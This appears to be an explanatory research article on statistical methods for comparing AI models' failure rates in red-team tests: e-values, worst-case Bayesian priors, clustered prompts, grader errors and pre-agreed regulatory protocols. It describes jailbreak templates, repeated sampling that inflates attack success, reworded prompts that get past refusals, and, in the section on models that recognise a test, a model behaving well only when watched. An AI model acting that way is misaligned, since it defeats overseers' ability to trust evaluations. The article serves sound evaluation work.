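If the tester had built the e-value for failure rates of 15% and 7.5%, the same result would give 2.6 instead of 7.4. Neither value reaches 20, so neither would justify rejecting equality at the 5% level. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so 7.4 gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the 0.115 from Fisher's exact test. A second batch with the same result would raise the e-value from 7.4 to 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55.

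A tester who chooses the wrong rates will need more trials but will not get more false alarms. Suppose the models really fail 15% and 1% of the time. At its average rate of growth, the e-value built for those rates would reach 20 after about 38 pairs, while the one built for 15% and 7.5% would take about 69. If the models were equally safe, each would reach 20 at most 5% of the time. With a Bayes factor, by contrast, a badly chosen prior can produce strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

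If the e-value is built for failure rates of 15% for the old model and 0% for the new one, the 3-and-0 result gives 9.0, which is the generalized likelihood ratio again and the highest value that any choice of rates could give. But a single failure by the new model would have permanently reduced the e-value to zero, so a developer would have to be very confident to choose 0% before testing. Choosing it afterwards would break the guarantee, as would calculating many e-values and publishing the largest. An average of several e-values is still an e-value, so if the developer chose 15% and 1% and the regulator chose 15% and 7.5%, they could report the mean of their e-values, 7.4 and 2.6, which is 5.0.

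### Letting the e-value learn

Testers who don't want to name two rates can start with a prior for each rate and update it after every pair. The e-value for the next pair then uses the current average rates. Turner and colleagues recommend a default Beta(0.18, 0.18) prior because the evidence grew quickly in their simulations, even for the least favorable pairs of true rates. The prior affects how quickly the evidence accumulates, but the error guarantee holds for any prior.

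However, the default e-value depends on the order of the results. If the old model's three failures come in the first three pairs, the default e-value after 20 pairs is 0.78. If they come in the last three, it is 3.5. In the first case, the old model's estimated failure rate quickly rises above one half, and the e-value then falls when the model passes its next trials. Both numbers are valid e-values, but it would be hard to explain to the developer why identical counts lead to different evidence. An e-value with fixed rates does not depend on the order. In the 0-and-0 example, the default e-value is exactly 1 because the two models' average rates are the same at every step.

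The guarantee also holds if testers look at the results as they come in. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. A tester can therefore stop after any pair, or add a new batch because the first one looked promising. Fisher's test loses its guarantee if testers use the results to decide when to stop or whether to continue.

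Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 and 42 weeks. The researchers stopped it early, after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it wrongly assumes that the researchers had fixed the size of both groups beforehand. According to Turner and colleagues, an e-value would also have justified stopping after six stillbirths, and its error guarantee would still have held.

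In simulations with early stopping, the default e-value needed about as many trials on average as Fisher's test needs in a fixed design, though it needed more in an unlucky case. *Safe Testing* (2019) compared two e-values with Fisher's test and a default Bayes factor, using only 10 trials per group and no early stopping. The tests differed mainly in which pairs of rates they distinguished well.

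Ordinary Bayes factors for two proportions do not give this protection. They average 1 under the null hypothesis only if the common rate is drawn from the prior. With one trial on each model and uniform priors, the Bayes factor for different rates is 1.5 if exactly one model fails and 0.75 otherwise. If the true common rate is 50%, it averages 1.125, so it is not an e-value. Turner and colleagues checked the standard Bayes factors for this kind of table that fit their set-up, and none was an e-value. The lower end of the range for three disagreements, 3.75, is an e-value because it compares the developer's average with the rival's best case. A regulator who wants both a Bayesian range and an error guarantee could use it.

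### What a small e-value means

In the 0-and-0 example, the e-value is 0.89 if the tester built it for failure rates of 15% and 1%, and 0.96 for 15% and 7.5%. Neither value should be read as evidence that the models are equally safe, because an e-value can be small either because the null hypothesis is true or because the tester bet on the wrong alternative. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme bet that pays back exactly one dollar whatever happens. It is a valid e-value, but it stays at 1 even if the null hypothesis is badly wrong. In the example, 0.89 only means that two clean runs are slightly less probable if the models fail 15% and 1% of the time than if both fail 8% of the time.

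A developer who wants to show that two models are nearly equal should therefore use the null hypothesis that their failure rates differ by more than a chosen margin, and build an e-value against it. *Exact anytime-valid confidence intervals for contingency tables and beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) extends the method to other null hypotheses and to intervals for the difference between two rates. These intervals remain valid if the tester stops early.

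Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 properties that different schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence. They give e-values only partial credit for being independent of the analyst, because two people can bet differently on the same data and end up with different amounts. They give p-values the same mark, because an analyst can choose among several test statistics. They also acknowledge that multiplying the e-values from several batches may give a different answer from analysing all the data together. The two answers agree when the rates are fixed, so the 55 above would also be the e-value for 6 failures in 40 trials against 0 in 40.

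### The least favourable prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, have long had to draw conclusions from tests with no failures. They often have some evidence about how the software was built, but not enough to justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 5%". They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the worst conclusion about the software.

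Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe the calculation for a single statement of this kind. Let the assessor be certain to degree 1 − α that the failure rate is at most y. After n clean trials, the prior with the highest expected failure rate has only two possible values. It puts a probability of 1 − α on y itself, the worst rate that the statement allows, and the remaining α on some higher rate z. The expected failure rate is then

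[y(1 − y)^n(1 − α) + z(1 − z)^n α] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − α) + (1 − z)^n α],

and the assessor chooses z to make this as high as possible. A z only slightly above y hardly raises the average, while a very high z would be almost impossible after n clean trials, so the worst value lies in between.

For the new model's 20 clean trials and the statement above, the worst z is 9.7% and the expected failure rate is 5.2%. Before the trials, the worst-case expected failure rate was 14.5%, with the remaining 10% of the probability at a failure rate of 100%. The trials have ruled out most of the very bad possibilities. But further clean trials would hardly help, because the worst-case prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly 5%, and the expected failure rate can't fall below that however many clean trials there are.

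The remedy is to make more statements. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%, the worst-case expectation after 20 clean trials drops from 5.2% to 2.2%. Each statement needs its own justification, and the method is meant to let the two parties argue about one or two probabilities and leave the rest of the prior to the calculation. As they add statements, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows this and gives a solution for any number of statements, including for tests in which some trials failed.

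### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues apply the method to a problem very close to the developer's, in which a new system replaces an old one with a known record and everyone thinks the new one is better. Regulators in several industries rely on such comparisons. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood and colleagues express the belief that the new system is better as a probability c that its failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

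If the old model's failure rate is known to be pA, and the regulator has confidence c that the new model is no worse, the worst-case expectation for the new model before any tests is 1 − (1 − pA)c. Suppose the old rate is 15% and the regulator is 90% sure that the new model is no worse. The worst case is then 23.5% before testing and 15.2% after 20 clean trials. Even if the regulator were certain that the new model is no worse, the worst case would still be 15%, because the new model could be exactly as bad as the old one. This would frustrate a developer, because a model with a 15% failure rate has less than a 4% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. To benefit more from its clean trials, the developer has to justify a more specific claim, such as a probability that the new model fails at most half as often as the old one.

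Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new system can be too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

Suppose, for example, that the old model's failure rate is either 1% or 15%, with equal probability. If we use this as the prior for the new model, its expected failure rate after 20 clean trials is 1.6%, because the trials nearly rule out 15%. Now suppose that the developer's changes do nothing if the old rate was 1%, but reduce it to 7% if it was 15%. The new model is then certainly no worse than the old one. But the improvement makes the bad case harder to detect, because a model that fails 7% of the time passes all 20 trials far more often than one that fails 15% of the time. The expected failure rate after 20 clean trials is therefore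 higher, at 2.3%.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend the approach to more general claims of improvement.

### Conservative about which claim?

Salako and Muhammad emphasise that the least favourable prior depends on the claim the assessor wants to make. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 5% and then sees 20 clean trials, the worst z is 9.7% for a claim about the next trial and 6.7% for a claim that the next 100 trials will all be clean. An assessor who calculated one prior and used it for both claims would be conservative about only one of them.

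For a claim about the failure rate, the worst case can be even more severe. Suppose the regulator wants a Bayes factor for "at most 5%" against "above 5%". The least favourable prior puts the rate at exactly 5% under the first hypothesis and just above 5% under the second. Any result is practically as likely under one rate as the other, so the Bayes factor is 1, however many clean trials are run. In the worst case, the trials are informative only if the regulator already has some confidence in a stricter limit than the one it wants to establish. If it is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1%, then 20 clean trials raise its worst-case confidence in "at most 5%" from 90% to 95%.

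Salako and Muhammad distinguish this conservatism from robustness. A robust analysis reports both the best and the worst conclusions that the allowed priors support, and a wide gap between them shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A conservative analysis reports only the worst, to be judged acceptable or not. This suits a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, because a model that passes under the least favourable prior passes under all the others. If the model does not pass, the regulator has learned very little about how safe it is, since nobody believes the worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad point out that such a prior treats most failure rates as impossible and serves only to interpret the evidence cautiously. The developer could then reasonably ask for the best conclusion to be reported as well.

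## When trials are not independent or not comparable

The Bayes factors, fiducial distributions and e-values described so far assume that no trial affects another, that each model has one failure rate, and that both models take the same test. If one of these assumptions is badly wrong, it can cause a much larger error than a poorly chosen prior would.

### Prompts that fail together

Red teams often write many prompts from one template, such as a role-play scene into which they insert different forbidden requests. If the scene gets one request past a model's safety training, it will probably get others past too. A tester therefore learns less from ten such prompts than from ten unrelated ones.

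The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results from one template are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it for agents that attempt each task several times, where it is the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If all templates are equally hard, ρ is 0. If prompts from the same template always fail or pass together, ρ is 1. With m prompts per template, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

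design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even a weak correlation makes a test less informative. For ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 1.9, so the test is equivalent to about half as many independent trials. With 25 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.4, and the test is equivalent to less than a third as many.

Suppose the 20 prompts in the 0-and-0 example come from two templates of ten prompts each, with ρ = 0.1. Each model then has the equivalent of 20/1.9, or about 10.5, independent trials. Under the uniform prior, the Bayes factor for equal rates drops from 10.8 to 11.5²/22, or 6.0. In the 3-and-0 example, dividing all the counts by 1.9 lowers the factor for "new rate lower" from 17.7 to 5.6. Both results drop from strong to moderate evidence on the verbal scale.

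Kaur warns that putting an effective number of trials into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the model's average rate p:

template's failure rate ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

For ρ = 0.1, s is 9. If a model fails 10% of the time on average, ten prompts from one template all pass with probability 0.48, compared with 0.35 for ten independent prompts. Clustering always makes a clean run more likely, so a clean run is weaker evidence of safety. Under this clustering model, the 0-and-0 Bayes factor is 7.6 when calculated numerically, assuming that the templates that are hard for one AI model are not especially hard for the other. The rough method therefore overcorrected somewhat. If ρ were 1, the 20 prompts would be equivalent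 to only two trials and the factor would be 1.8.

Two clean runs contain almost no information about ρ, so someone has to choose its value. The developer and the regulator could disagree about that value, just as they disagreed about the prior.

Writing more prompts from the same templates adds little information. With two templates and ρ = 0.1, even a million prompts give less information than 20 independent trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a text classifier is checked against 400 hand-labelled texts. If ρ = 0.1 and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points when each person wrote ten of the texts and 9.3 points when each wrote 50.

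Clustering affects e-values too. The e-value for pairs of trials allows the common failure rate to change from pair to pair, so its guarantee still holds if a template is equally hard for both models, but can fail if some templates break only one of them. All three failures in the 3-and-0 example might come from one such template, in which case the e-value would count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

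### Error bars for small tests

Evaluators who report error bars for language models mostly use the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 failures in 20 trials, it runs from −0.6% to 30.6%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. For 0 failures in 20, it has zero width, which would imply that the failure rate is certain to be zero.

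In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian method designed for proportions, did well at every size.

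The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, most of which are far from zero, so it understates the problem for rare failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials. When that happens, the interval shrinks to zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage at that rate is only about 63%.

In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions into clusters, each with its own rate. In small tests, the central-limit intervals did not have the right coverage even with a standard correction for clustering. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every test size. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that these methods used as their prior. In further simulations with other true rates,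 the Bayesian intervals were often too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the central-limit intervals. None of these further simulations focused on failure rates as low as 1%.

### What counts as one trial

An expert who attacks a model usually learns from each attempt and adjusts the next, so Kaur argues that a campaign of 100 attempts is one trial. To get a second trial, the team would have to start again with another operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign. If all 100 attempts fail to break the model, counting them as independent clean trials would favour a failure rate of 1% over 10% by a factor of about 14,000. Counting the campaign as one clean trial would favour 1% by a factor of 1.1. Kaur considers counting attempts as separate trials the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse likelihood ratios in its own favour.

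Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar confusion. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of these were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users normally see one response, so the rate per response matters more to them, but only the rate per prompt can be calculated from the card.

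The average can also hide a prompt that nearly always works. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, each of 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but the analysis gave a 90% probability that it refused at least one less than 2% of the time.

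Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reworded prompts that two GPT-4-series models had refused, without changing their meaning. Both models still refused more than 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one reworded version that a model did not refuse.

A tester who wants the average failure rate should therefore spend the budget on new prompts, while one who is worried about the worst prompt has to repeat each prompt many times. With few repeats, the estimate for the worst prompt depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts five times each. If each prompt has its own uniform prior, the posterior still implies that the worst prompt probably fails more than half the time. This happens because the priors are independent, so the 500 refusals provide only five pieces of evidence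 about each prompt. Kher and colleagues also assume independent prompts and acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Whether two attack success rates measure the same thing

A developer might compare its attack success rate with one published by a competitor or regulator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper treats each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the test as well as the model. Two rates are comparable if those probabilities are meaningful to compare and each test measures its own probability accurately.

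Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2. One method succeeded on 89% of the prompts and the other on 31%. But the first method sampled 392 responses to each prompt and picked the most promising, while the second produced a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

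They also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 prompts from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods and gave them to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of these methods' apparent success may have come from trying many times.

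Comparing attack success rates without accounting for the number of attempts per prompt can make a safer model look more dangerous. If model A fails on 1% of attempts and its tester tries each prompt 50 times, the tester reports an attack success rate of about 39%. If model B fails on 5% of attempts and its tester tries each prompt once, the tester reports 5%. No prior can correct this, because the two testers are measuring different things.

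Their second condition, accurate measurement, can fail because of the prompts. In the same study of 17 methods, the "harmful" prompts about adult content included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate without doing anything unsafe.

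Their argument covers only tests that produce rates for comparison, not searches for a single working attack.

### Mistakes by automated graders

Testers often use another language model to decide whether a response is a failure. If the true failure rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected recorded rate is

(share of true failures flagged) · α + (share of harmless responses flagged) · (1 − α).

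In their example, two models both truly fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the recorded failure rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the grader flags 90% of the first model's failures and 30% of its harmless responses, but only 76% and 16% for the second. Reporting a grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough when comparing models. A grader's error rates can also differ between models in practice. Another team found that its graders often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes with other models.

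False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, only about 2% of recorded failures are false alarms when the model truly fails half the time. When the model fails 1% of the time, the recorded rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of recorded failures are false alarms. These errors also make it harder to tell a true rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. At its average rate of growth, the Bayes factor favoring 0.5% would reach 10 after about 1,500 trials with a perfect grader, but would take about 6,300 with this one, even if the tester knew both error rates exactly.

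A run with no recorded failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the grader misses some failures. If the grader misses half of them, 20 recorded passes favour a failure rate of 1% over 10% by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 6.7 if it catches them all.

Asking the same grader several times helps little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge ten times whether each answer to a set of reasoning questions was correct. Each model tended to repeat its mistakes. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the paper's statistical model, even an unlimited number would be worth less than two.

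Ignoring this correlation made the results look far too certain. Zhang and Martinez used a standard model to estimate how often each grader accepted a wrong answer. Its 95% intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of grader, instructions and question set. The intervals from a beta-binomial version contained that rate in 90% of the combinations on the balanced set and 57% on a harder one. Most of the misses on the harder set came from graders that were no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

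Human labels helped more. Where the grader did better than that, having people label 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. Zhang and Martinez note that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers to match the true mix of right and wrong ones. The benefit would probably be smaller still in a red-team test with rare failures. If 1% of 250 responses are failures, a random tenth of the responses will contain no failures more than three quarters of the time. With only 20 trials per model, though, people can read every response.

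### Models that recognise a test

Kaur points out that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model might have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. If the model decides once to behave well throughout the test, all the trials depend on that decision, as if they came from a single template with a very high ρ.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and passing every trial, and otherwise fails each trial with probability 10%. Twenty clean trials then favour a model that never fails over this one by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 8.2 earlier, and more clean trials can never raise the factor above 2. The regulator would learn more from making the test harder to recognise than from adding trials.

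### Which faults more trials would cure

More trials reduce the uncertainty from clustering if they use new templates, and the uncertainty from expert campaigns if new operators start from scratch. They can also make up for a grader's mistakes if the grader's error rates are known. They do not help if the tests measure different things, the prompts are not actually harmful, or the model behaves well only when tested.

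If the grader treats the two models differently, more trials can make the comparison more misleading. Suppose both models truly fail 0.1% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those failures, but it wrongly flags 3% of the old model's harmless responses and 0.5% of the new model's. With 20 trials on each model, there is about an 83% chance that the tester records at most one failure in total and rightly concludes very little. With 1,000 trials on each, the expected counts are about 31 failures for the old model and 6 for the new one. Under the uniform prior, those counts give a Bayes factor above 100 in favor of different failure rates, even though the models are equally safe.

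## How a developer and a regulator can settle the analysis in advance

The developer and the regulator can avoid much of the argument over corrections by agreeing on the analysis before anyone runs a trial. Once the results are in, each knows which correction for a faulty grader or a repeated template would help its side, and will argue for it.

### How far the courtroom comparison holds

A developer and a regulator can each choose a prior to suit their own side, as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can. However, a regulator who finds 20 trials inconclusive can often ask for 20 more, whereas a prosecutor has only the glass fragments that the police found. A developer and a regulator can also choose a prior before they know whom it will help, while forensic experts argue over one when the measurements already exist. The two sides will probably meet again over the next model, and a prior that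 helps the developer now may hurt it then. The uniform prior, for example, helps a company that wants to show that two models are equally safe and hurts one that wants to show an improvement.

A forensic expert can report a Bayes factor and leave the prior odds to a jury with no stake in the case. A regulator is both a party to the dispute and the jury, which makes its position harder to defend. An outside evaluator could take the expert's role and report only the counts and the Bayes factors.

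An agreement made in advance is much less useful if the developer already knows the results. Developers test their own models first, so a developer could propose attacks that it knows its new model resists. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep collections of test prompts under controlled access, and wants laboratories to register the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide on a release.

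### The odds that a release requires

The parties also have to agree on how much evidence is enough. Suppose that wrongly releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as wrongly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model then has the lower expected cost if

L × P(unsafe) ≤ P(safe),

which means that the odds of "unsafe" after the trials must be at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds of "unsafe", O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor for "unsafe". Kaur therefore arrives at the rule

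ratio for "unsafe" ≤ 1/(L × O).

With even prior odds and L = 100, the ratio must be at most 1/100, so the trials must favour safety by at least 100 to 1.

The evidence required depends only on the product of L and O, which makes agreement easier. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a delay, but starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the model is safe, needs the same evidence as one who starts with even odds and a loss ratio of 10. The parties can therefore agree on a threshold of 10 to 1 without agreeing on how likely the model is to be safe or how bad a wrongful release would be.

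Twenty clean trials rarely meet a threshold of 100 to 1. They favour a failure rate of 1% over 10% by a factor of 6.7, so if the regulator starts at even odds, they justify release only when the loss ratio is 6.7 or lower. With a loss ratio of 100, the regulator would have to start with odds of about 15 to 1 that the model is safe. If the question is whether the rate is 0.5% or 1%, the factor is only 1.1 and the regulator would have to start at about 90 to 1, so the decision depends almost entirely on the regulator's prior opinion.

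Twenty clean trials can favour safety by 100 to 1 only if the "unsafe" failure rate is at least 20.6%, even when the "safe" hypothesis is that the model never fails, because 0.794^20 is 0.01. If the "unsafe" rate is 10% and the "safe" rate is 1%, the developer needs 49 clean trials. It could also use better trials, such as campaigns by the skilled red team considered earlier. Each failed campaign favours safety by a factor of 9, so three independent ones would reach 729 to 1.

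This rule is crude because it treats all unsafe models as equally harmful and considers only release and delay. A regulator with a factor of 6.7 can also order more trials, which is sensible if they would prevent losses greater than the expense of running them. The loss ratio also depends on the comparison. Replacing a model already in use with one that fails just as often may do little extra harm, unless the new model is more capable and its failures are more serious.

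### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, deals with a similar conflict of interest. On 12 January 2026, it announced a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) and opened it to public comment for 60 days. The draft does not bind companies, and a final version would not either. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarises the central message as being that the FDA accepts Bayesian methods, but companies should justify them with explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors and an advance evaluation of how the design would perform.

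A success criterion typically has the form

P(effect > a) > c.

Before the trial, the company specifies the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, a, and the posterior probability, c, required for the effect to be at least that large. For a red-team test, the effect could be the reduction in the failure rate. The FDA describes ways to choose the two numbers. The company can set them so that an ineffective drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company can instead choose c by deciding what chance, 1 − c, of the drug not working is acceptable. It can also weigh the loss from approving an ineffective drug against the loss from rejecting an effective one, as the rule with L and O does.

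A sceptical prior treats very large effects as improbable. The FDA suggests considering one when similar drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be more than a small improvement on an existing one. The second situation is common when comparing successive AI models from one company. An enthusiastic prior includes some belief that the drug works. Analysts who look at the results before the trial ends can use both, the sceptical prior to guard against declaring success after a lucky start and the enthusiastic prior to guard against giving up after an unlucky one. The FDA acknowledges that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

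The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol, and tells them to allow time to agree on it with the agency. If the prior uses earlier trials, settling the details before the company sees the results of those trials can help. The maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, used a Bayesian analysis to combine its final trial with an earlier one, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. A red team could similarly base its prior on earlier tests of the old model, provided the attacks and scoring are comparable.

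The company then simulates the trial many times to see how often the analysis would reach the wrong conclusion. It draws the true effects from one prior, called the design prior, and analyses the simulated data with another, the analysis prior. Trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, shows what happens if the analysis prior is wrong. The FDA warns that the choice of analysis prior matters more in small trials, and that a supposedly noninformative prior can put weight on values that everyone knows are unlikely, as the uniform prior does for failure rates.

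Simulations can also show that a test is too small to be worth running. Kaur simulated a conventional significance test with 520 prompts per model and found that it would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time.

### Who can test frontier models, and on what terms

The FDA can insist on an agreed analysis because companies need its approval to sell a drug. In AI, the European Commission comes closest to this power. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially under standardised protocols, but it doesn't specify a statistical method or prior.

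In the United States, testing is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it prescribes an analysis. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their controls, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mascellino's article mentions no statistical standard in the accord. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and those meetings would be a good place to choose a statistical standard.

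AI companies decide most of what outside evaluators can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

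A statistical agreement could become useless if a company redacted the failure counts from a red-team report, because outsiders could not recalculate the Bayes factor with another prior. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about how much AI speeds up research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. The parties should therefore agree in advance that the failure counts will be public.

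On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

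*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access for Transluce, the nonprofit research lab that published it. Transluce has six weeks of access from early December and takes no payment. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

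*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for security, but a fix can change the failure rate, so the parties need to decide beforehand whether the evaluator will repeat the trials on the repaired model.

Transluce's published terms don't specify a statistical method or prior. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, disputes, interviews with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none of them is about statistical analysis. Anthropic asks for expertise and independence. The evaluators and the companies therefore seem free to agree on a method.

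### A protocol for the 3-and-0 example

Suppose the developer and the regulator want to settle whether the new model is safer than the old one. Before testing, they could agree on the following, with numbers chosen for illustration. As in the earlier analysis of paired trials, θ is the probability that, when an attack breaks only one of the models, it breaks the old one.

| Item | Agreed before testing |
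|---|---|
| Hypotheses | "Safer" means that θ is above one half; "no safer" means that it is one half or below |
| Trial unit | One attack from a new template, run once on each model in a fresh session |
| Attacks and scoring | The regulator chooses attacks that the developer has not seen, and people score the responses without knowing which model wrote them |
| Sceptical prior for θ | Beta(10, 10) |
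| Enthusiastic prior for θ | Beta(3, 1) |
| Loss ratio | 100 |
| When to analyse | After every 20 pairs, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Accept the developer's claim | If the odds of "safer" reach 100 to 1 under the sceptical prior |
| Reject it early | If the odds of "safer" fall below even under the enthusiastic prior |

The ratio θ/(1 − θ) equals the old model's odds of failing divided by the new model's. The sceptical prior gives even odds on which model is safer, and a 95% probability that the two models' odds of failing differ by a factor of at most about 2.5. The enthusiastic prior gives odds of 7 to 1 that the new model is safer. Each prior covers both hypotheses, so it also sets the prior odds, and the parties can compare the odds after the trials directly with the loss ratio.

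After 20 pairs, three attacks have broken only the old model and none has broken only the new one. The sceptical prior updates to Beta(13, 10), under which the probability of "no safer" is 0.262. The enthusiastic prior updates to Beta(6, 1), under which that probability is (1/2)^6, or 1/64. The table also shows how strongly the trials themselves favour "safer" over each rival hypothesis.

| Prior | Odds of "safer" before | Odds of "safer" after | Bayes factor against "less safe" | Bayes factor against "equally safe" |
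|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Enthusiastic | 7 | 63 | 9 | 4.5 |

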